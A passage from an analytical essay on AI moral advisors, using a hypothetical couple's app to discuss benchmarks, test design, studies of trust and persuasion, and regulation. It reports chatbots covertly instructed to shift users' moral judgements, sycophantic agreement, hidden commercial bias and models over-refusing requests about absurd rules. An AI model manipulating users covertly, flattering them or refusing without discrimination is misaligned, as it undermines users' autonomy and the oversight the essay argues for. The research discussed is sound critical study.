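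A much simplified rubric for Ann and Greg's question might give an analysis 3 marks for considering an adopted child's needs, 3 for explaining how it weighs a family against the climate, and 2 for noting that a child's emissions depend on future policy. An analysis that left out only the adopted child's needs would score 5 out of 8, or 63%. Its score would be the same whichever of the three options it recommended, so the method suits questions on which reasonable people disagree.

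In a later comparison of 13 models, scores ranged from 63% to 75%. It is unclear whether those scores are poor, because the philosophers wrote rubrics and not answers, so nobody knows what a good human answer would score. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Menghang Zhu and Lazar, therefore had models write rubrics too. Those by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and even a model with only three billion parameters covered 81%. This shows that the models know which considerations might matter, but not that they can tell which ones matter most, since a long enough list will cover most of what anyone else thinks of.

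Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers broke their own instructions by writing criteria that were too specific. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria and proposed more general wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked. With the new wording, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, because they combined several demands or required a particular line of argument. But general criteria are also easier to meet, and two of the models taking the test had helped to rewrite it. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. They weren't far apart before the changes either. It seems more likely that the test mostly detects whether a response mentions the expected points than that small models reason about ethics nearly as well as the best ones. This would also fit Chiu and colleagues' finding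 that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predict how well it does on their benchmark.

A rubric can't show whether the points mentioned influenced the verdict. Lazar also co-wrote the survey, both studies of buried facts and this reanalysis, so much of the evidence here, both pessimistic and optimistic, comes from one research group and reflects its views of what good moral reasoning involves.

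### A test plan for the couple's app

No single test establishes competence, but the makers of Ann and Greg's app could combine several that fail in different ways. They should write new cases for every test and keep the cases private, so that the model can't have learned the answers in training.

The app's makers could begin with clear cases about families, such as the hidden vasectomy, or a couple who plan to adopt a child and send the child back if school reports are poor. They should include a case only if people from very different traditions agree on the answer. If the app gets all of 200 varied cases right, its makers can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1.5% of cases of that kind. That would rule out a dangerous app but, like the easy questions users can try for themselves, would give almost no evidence of how it handles hard cases.

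Next, the makers could alter things that shouldn't matter, such as the couple's names, the order of the options or a remark that their dog has just died. They would need to ask each version many times. If the app recommends remaining childless in 82% of replies to the original question and 77% of replies to the altered one, the difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly a thousand replies to each version. The test would miss an app that is consistently wrong. It also relies on the makers' moral judgement about what is irrelevant. Names are clearly irrelevant, but people disagree about whether a couple's income should affect advice about having a child.

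The makers could also test whether the app responds to changes that should matter, because an app that ignores everything passes the test of irrelevant changes. They could add that Greg has never wanted children, or that the couple already know a child who needs a home. A panel would record in advance which way each fact ought to move the advice. The makers could also raise the forecast of the child's emissions in seven steps and check that the case against having a child never gets weaker.

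Current models may well fail a graded test like that. In one experiment Lazar describes, models compared statements that came in seven increasingly weighty versions. The models put the seven versions in the right order about 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with unrelated statements, even the best models scored only 70% to 80% for choosing consistently with that order. In another of Lazar's experiments, users asked for help getting round a rule. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether the rule was fair or absurd, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the two somewhat better.

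An app's judgement could still change in the right direction for the wrong reason, perhaps because the word "reluctant" usually appears in warnings. The makers could check for this with look-alike cases, such as one where Greg was reluctant years ago but isn't any more, though they would catch only the false cues they thought to test.

To test whether the app notices buried facts, the makers could hide one important sentence in a long conversation about something else. Greg might mention, between questions about a new kitchen, that Ann agrees with him these days because "it isn't worth the row". The makers should count how often the app addresses that fact, not how similar its answers are on average. They should also avoid moral vocabulary and give the same conversation to people for comparison. The test covers only facts whose importance the makers recognised, so it can't reveal a blind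 spot they share with the app.

Some facts won't be in the conversation. The makers could leave out whether both partners want a child, then see whether the app asks before it recommends anything. The models in Kilov and Hendy's first experiment were fairly good at naming missing information, and four of the six did better than lay people. But the researchers had asked them to do this, and a user like Ann probably wouldn't. An app could also pass by asking 20 questions every time, so it should get credit only for questions whose answers could change its advice. Even then, the test can't show how the app would respond if a user lies or doesn't know the answer.

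Expert reviewers could then mark the app's reasons against a rubric. They should also mark answers by thoughtful people, without knowing which answers are the app's, to supply the comparison that MoReBench lacks. Galatolo and colleagues suggest a useful division of the reasoning, in which the advisor lists the possible actions and their likely consequences, works out what abstract values require in the situation, and then checks each action against those requirements. For Ann and Greg, the advisor might decide that fairness requires giving more say to whoever would do most of the childcare. A reviewer who thinks this misreads fairness can mark that step down even if the rest follows logically. Reviewers may still be swayed by order and wording, as the ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments were, and they can't see whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

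Finally, the makers could follow users for years, which is the plan's only test of how the advice affects people's lives. They might randomly choose half of the couples who agree to take part to receive a recommendation, and give the other half only the arguments for each option. After one year and after five, they could ask both groups what they did, whether they understand their decision and whether they still endorse it. They should ask similar questions of other people affected, such as grandparents and, eventually, adopted children.

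Follow-up would still miss a good deal. People tend to come to accept their choices, and parents rarely say that they regret having a child. Couples who separated might stop replying. The results would also leave out the people of 2100, whose interests were half of the question. After five years, the makers would have replaced the model several times, so the results would apply only to an old version of the advisor.

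## Whether people trust the advisor, and whether they should

Ann and Greg have to decide now how much weight to give the app's answer, because they can't wait five years for a follow-up study. Their decision depends partly on whether they trust the app. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), Everett, Claessens and colleagues point out that researchers use "trust" to mean several different things.

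Trust in the narrow sense is an attitude, which psychologists usually define as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on advice or changing one's mind because of it. An advisor is trustworthy if it deserves trust. Greg might say that he would never trust an app on something so personal, yet lean further towards childlessness after reading its verdict. His behaviour would then not match his stated attitude, and neither would show whether the app deserved his trust.

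Some philosophers think it makes no sense to trust an AI, because trust presupposes that the other party has goodwill or can honour a commitment. On this view, people can rely on an app as they rely on a chair, but they can't trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should. In one study they describe, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

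### Good and bad advice, followed or not

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the advisor is on the kind of question asked. Researchers measure this by comparing what people do when the advice is good and when it is bad.

| | The user follows it | The user doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | The user benefits | Under-reliance |
| Bad advice | Over-reliance | The user avoids a mistake |

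Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI when they should. Suppose an app gives good advice to 80 couples and bad advice to 20, and 60 of the 100 follow it. If they choose at random whether to follow it, about 12 of the 20 badly advised couples will act on the bad advice. If they are good at spotting mistakes, the 60 might include only 2 of those couples. The app's makers would see the same level of reliance in both cases, and a survey might also find the same level of trust.

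Even a score that counts all four outcomes can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 61.8% of cases with the simplest display and 66.9% with the most detailed one. But the detailed display didn't help them tell good advice from bad, and they would have scored 75% by following the AI every time.

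*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice. If Ann had already decided not to have children and the app agreed, this measure would leave her out, because nobody could tell whether she had relied on the app.

All these measures need an answer key, so researchers can use them on clear moral cases but not on Ann and Greg's question. For questions like theirs, researchers can measure only how much people trust an advisor and how much its advice changes their judgements.

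### What people say about trusting AI advisors

Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. Each participant then read recommendations from either two human advisors or two AI advisors. The AI advisors gave the same advice as the human ones, for the same reasons. Participants trusted the AI advisors less, were less willing to consult them on other issues and would blame people more for following them.

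The gap in trust was small, at 0.12 standard deviations in the first study and 0.29 in the second, which had 1,030 participants. Agreement with the advice mattered more, with standardised effects of about 0.5 to 0.6. Participants who agreed with an AI were also less inclined than those who agreed with a human to expect to agree again.

Participants also distrusted utilitarian advice. This was clearest when the advice was to kill someone as a means of saving others, and it held even after Myers and Everett allowed for whether participants agreed with the advice. In that case, human advisors lost more trust than AI ones, perhaps because people expect machines to be utilitarian. This is awkward for developers because, as University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* notes, people expect AI to give utilitarian advice and trust it less for doing so.

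The second study also included milder dilemmas, which are closer to Ann and Greg's. In one, a woman had planned to spend a week building houses for a charity but could stay with her lonely, housebound mother instead. Participants had less trust in advisors who put the greater good first. This time the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' agreement with the advisor, so the distrust seems to have come mainly from disagreement.

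The advice to "remain childless for the sake of the climate" also puts strangers ahead of family. Many people would probably distrust an app that gave this advice and trust one that told the couple to have a baby, regardless of which gave the better argument. An app's makers could therefore raise users' trust just by having it give advice that matches what most people already think.

### What people do with the advice

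*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally said they trusted human moral advisors more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still adjusted their moral judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on duties and rules. According to Everett and colleagues, the adjustment was about as large for an AI as for a human.

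Landes and colleagues studied what makes AI advice persuasive. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 when another buyer would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one. The table gives the results, some of them calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | What happened to people's answers |
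|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | Whether the advice carried an AI's name or a philosopher's | Those given selfish advice ended up 13 to 15 points more selfish than those given unselfish advice, with no significant difference between the labels |
| 2 | 490 | Whether the AI had given useful or useless advice beforehand | Selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups |
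| 3 | 663 | Whether selfish advice came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones | Answers moved about 10 points towards the selfish option with good reasons, 7 towards it with none and 7 away from it with absurd ones |

In the first study, participants rated the philosopher more reliable than the AI, by 58 points to 51 out of 100. The label had no clear effect on how much the advice influenced them. But with 189 people, the study could have missed a difference of around ten points, so the two may not have been equally persuasive.

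However, other research makes a large difference unlikely. Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, reports four further studies, none of which found a meaningful difference between AI and human advisors. In one, participants received both kinds of advice at once. When the two conflicted, they went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it. In another, many participants changed their minds after hearing advice against a choice they had already made. This independent support matters because Everett co-wrote both the Myers and Landes papers.

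The second Landes study provides the most worrying evidence that users may not learn which advisors to avoid. Participants first asked an AI for advice on problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had secretly instructed the AI to give useless advice. For example, when one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the AI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless AI's quality at −33 and the good one's at 38. Yet when both AIs later gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, the useless one was about as persuasive as the good one.

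This may be more reasonable than it looks, because participants may have judged the last piece of advice on its merits rather than by its source. The third study tested that explanation by removing the reasons. If people were weighing the arguments, advice without reasons should have influenced them much less than advice with good reasons, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems "good enough".

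Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. The version without reasons matched the other's length by restating the dilemma and ending with the chance to sell the laptop for $300, which is most of the argument for the selfish option. Reasons may matter more when they contain something users hadn't thought of. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's bridge experiment had the same limitation.

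Participants' own accounts wouldn't have revealed much of this. In the third study, they largely reported that the AI hadn't affected their answers and rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change them. So even if Ann and Greg say they only glanced at the app's answer out of curiosity, it may still have influenced them.

### Whether the influence lasts

For a couple who will talk for months before deciding, a chatbot's influence matters mainly if it lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and retested 47 of them 14 to 16 days later. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed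 to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics.

The first chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness when they had rated it below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the average rating of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The standardised effects were 0.83 and 1.05, both large. Only 26 people had rated an act low enough for the chatbot to condemn it, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

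Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not significant in either direction. It is safer to conclude that the effect didn't fade noticeably.

The design also has a weakness. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The comparison with the neutral chatbot doesn't fully solve this, because the ratings for those acts started at about 5.5 on average and had no obvious direction to drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled the problem out, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed ratings towards the extremes would have been a better test. Ratings of a few short scenarios are also a narrow measure of "moral values", and participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers didn't change consistently.

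Still, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, even though it had changed their answers. Nobody asked them directly whether they had noticed an attempt to persuade them, so some may have. But if Ann and Greg's app had a similar instruction to favour one option, they couldn't count on noticing its influence.

### Why users' trust is a poor safeguard

A company might argue that its app needs little outside control because people will stop using it if it gives bad advice. This would protect users only if people trust bad advisors less than good ones and rely less on advisors they don't trust.

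Trust depended only partly on the quality of the advice. Participants in the second Landes study did lose trust in an AI that gave ridiculous advice. But in Myers and Everett's studies, trust depended heavily on whether people agreed with the advice, so it would fall after good advice they disagreed with and rise after bad advice they agreed with. Trust also seemed to have little effect on how much the advice influenced people. Those who trusted AI less than humans moved about as far towards its advice as towards human advice, and a bad record lowered trust in an advisor without making its next piece of advice clearly less persuasive.

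People learn to rely less on a bad advisor when someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants found out after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to follow the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

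Participants had found these factual questions difficult, so they may have had little basis for resisting a confident argument. But people also tend to ask for moral advice when they are unsure, and Ann and Greg, like the participants who got no feedback, won't be told afterwards whether their decision was right. The app could give them some feedback by letting them check its factual claims, such as its estimate of a child's emissions, but this wouldn't help them judge how it weighs the climate against a family.

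The best reply is that people reject obviously bad advice. In the third Landes study, the absurd version of the advice warned that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell too cheaply. It pushed people towards keeping the promise to the uncle, the opposite of what the AI recommended. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so the result needs replicating, but it would be surprising if such advice had persuaded many people.

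The shifts were also moderate. In the two groups given good reasons or no reasons, the average answer moved from 25 to 17 on a scale where 50 was the most unselfish answer, so people still leaned towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues say the persuasion they found was far from overriding. Ann and Greg would also have more time than the participants and could argue with each other.

This reply is right about ridiculous advice, but current chatbots seldom give it unless someone asks them to. Bad moral advice is more likely to sound fluent and reasonable but leave out something important, such as the fact that Greg has stopped saying what he wants. People who check only whether advice seems good enough won't notice what is missing. Moderate shifts also matter when millions of people use the same app, because some will already be close to changing their minds.

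Users may also have a motive to trust bad advice, since they have little reason to question an advisor that lets them do what suits them. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. In the second Landes study, selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average and unselfish advice by 15. This may be partly because most people started on the unselfish side and had more room to move towards the selfish one.

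Raising people's trust in AI advisors is therefore a poor goal in itself. So is lowering it, since people who distrust a good advisor miss out on its advice. Everett and colleagues argue that whether a system is trustworthy matters more than whether people trust it. If users can't reliably tell whether a system is trustworthy, other people have to make sure that it is.

### What would make an advisor deserve trust

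An advisor must be competent to deserve trust, but a competent advisor can still serve someone else's interests. People judge human advisors partly by their motives. An app has no motives, or none that anyone can check, but the company behind it does.

The first requirement is therefore that the provider's interests don't distort the advice. An app that earned commission from fertility clinics would fail this requirement, and one that sold advertising to them might too. Teng and colleagues point to the growing movement to put advertisements into chatbots such as ChatGPT. Charging a subscription instead removes the advertisers, but the company still has a reason to keep its customers pleased by flattering them.

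The law deals mainly with extreme cases. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might use this ban against an app with secret instructions to talk couples out of having children, but would find it much harder to use against an app that mentioned fertility treatment slightly too often. Britain adopted a stricter rule for financial advice at the end of 2012, when it banned commission on advice about retail investments. No equivalent rule covers moral advice, so for now users depend on companies' promises about their own conduct.

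Someone also has to answer for any harm the advice causes, and nobody will if the makers and users both blame the AI. Even if users are responsible for what they do with the advice, as Møller holds, the makers may be responsible for giving it carelessly or dishonestly. Everett and colleagues warn that talk of "trustworthy AI" can shift attention from developers to the system itself, which can't pay compensation or feel ashamed. Users may feel less responsible too. In a simulated drone strike, people who had help from an AI considered themselves less responsible for the decision than people who had none.

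A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was negligent. But the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, and not regret. A couple who remained childless on bad advice and regretted it at fifty would probably have no claim, even if they could show that the app had changed their minds. Ann and Greg live in London, where the directive doesn't apply and Britain's older law may not cover software at all.

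Outside auditors would help with both problems, because they can look for hidden instructions and commercial bias. They should be able to publish their findings without the company's approval, and they shouldn't depend on the company for future work. They would also need to repeat the audit whenever the company changed the model, because findings about the old version would be weak evidence about the new one.

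The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which does not include advice to private people on moral questions. A voluntary EU code for the most advanced general models calls for companies to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, often with outside evaluators. These assessments are worth doing, but a model could pass one and still give a couple bad advice about adoption. An optional certificate of the kind Erler and Müller propose would be only as reliable as the checks behind it. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse labels for "trustworthy" AI to win trust they haven't earned, much as companies exaggerate how green their products are.

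Users also need a way to contest a verdict. They can already argue with a chatbot, which is useful when they have spotted a factual mistake. But a model that tends to agree with its user may change its answer after a bad objection as readily as after a good one, so the change doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. Suppose Ann thinks the app has counted her future grandchildren's emissions twice. She should be able to send the case to a person who can inspect the calculation, explain the result and correct any mistake for all users. If the mistake affected earlier users, the company should tell them.

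British and EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some important decisions that a computer makes about them without meaningful human involvement, such as rejecting a loan application. It does little for Ann and Greg, because the app only advises them and they make the decision. Being free to ignore advice protects people, but less so if they move towards advice from sources they say they distrust.

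An advisor should have limits on which questions it answers. In 2024, Myers and Everett noted that ChatGPT was not designed to give moral advice and might decline some morally weighted questions. Delphi and the Singer chatbot also came with warnings. Such warnings are easy for a company to add but may not change what users do. A firmer limit would restrict what the system does. For example, an app might explain the arguments about having children but refuse to give a verdict until both partners have described what they want.

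In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A similar ban on moral advice would be hard to define, because a question about a job or a sick parent can also be a moral question, and it would stop people from getting help that many find useful. It makes more sense to limit verdicts in particular situations, such as when a user seems to be under pressure from a partner or the decision concerns someone whose side the app hasn't heard.

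Media Evolution's essay also describes a future in which humanity willingly puts AI moral advisors in charge. Those advisors would need much stricter limits than an app for couples. Ann and Greg can delete their app and ask a friend, but people governed by an advisor would need the power to overrule it.
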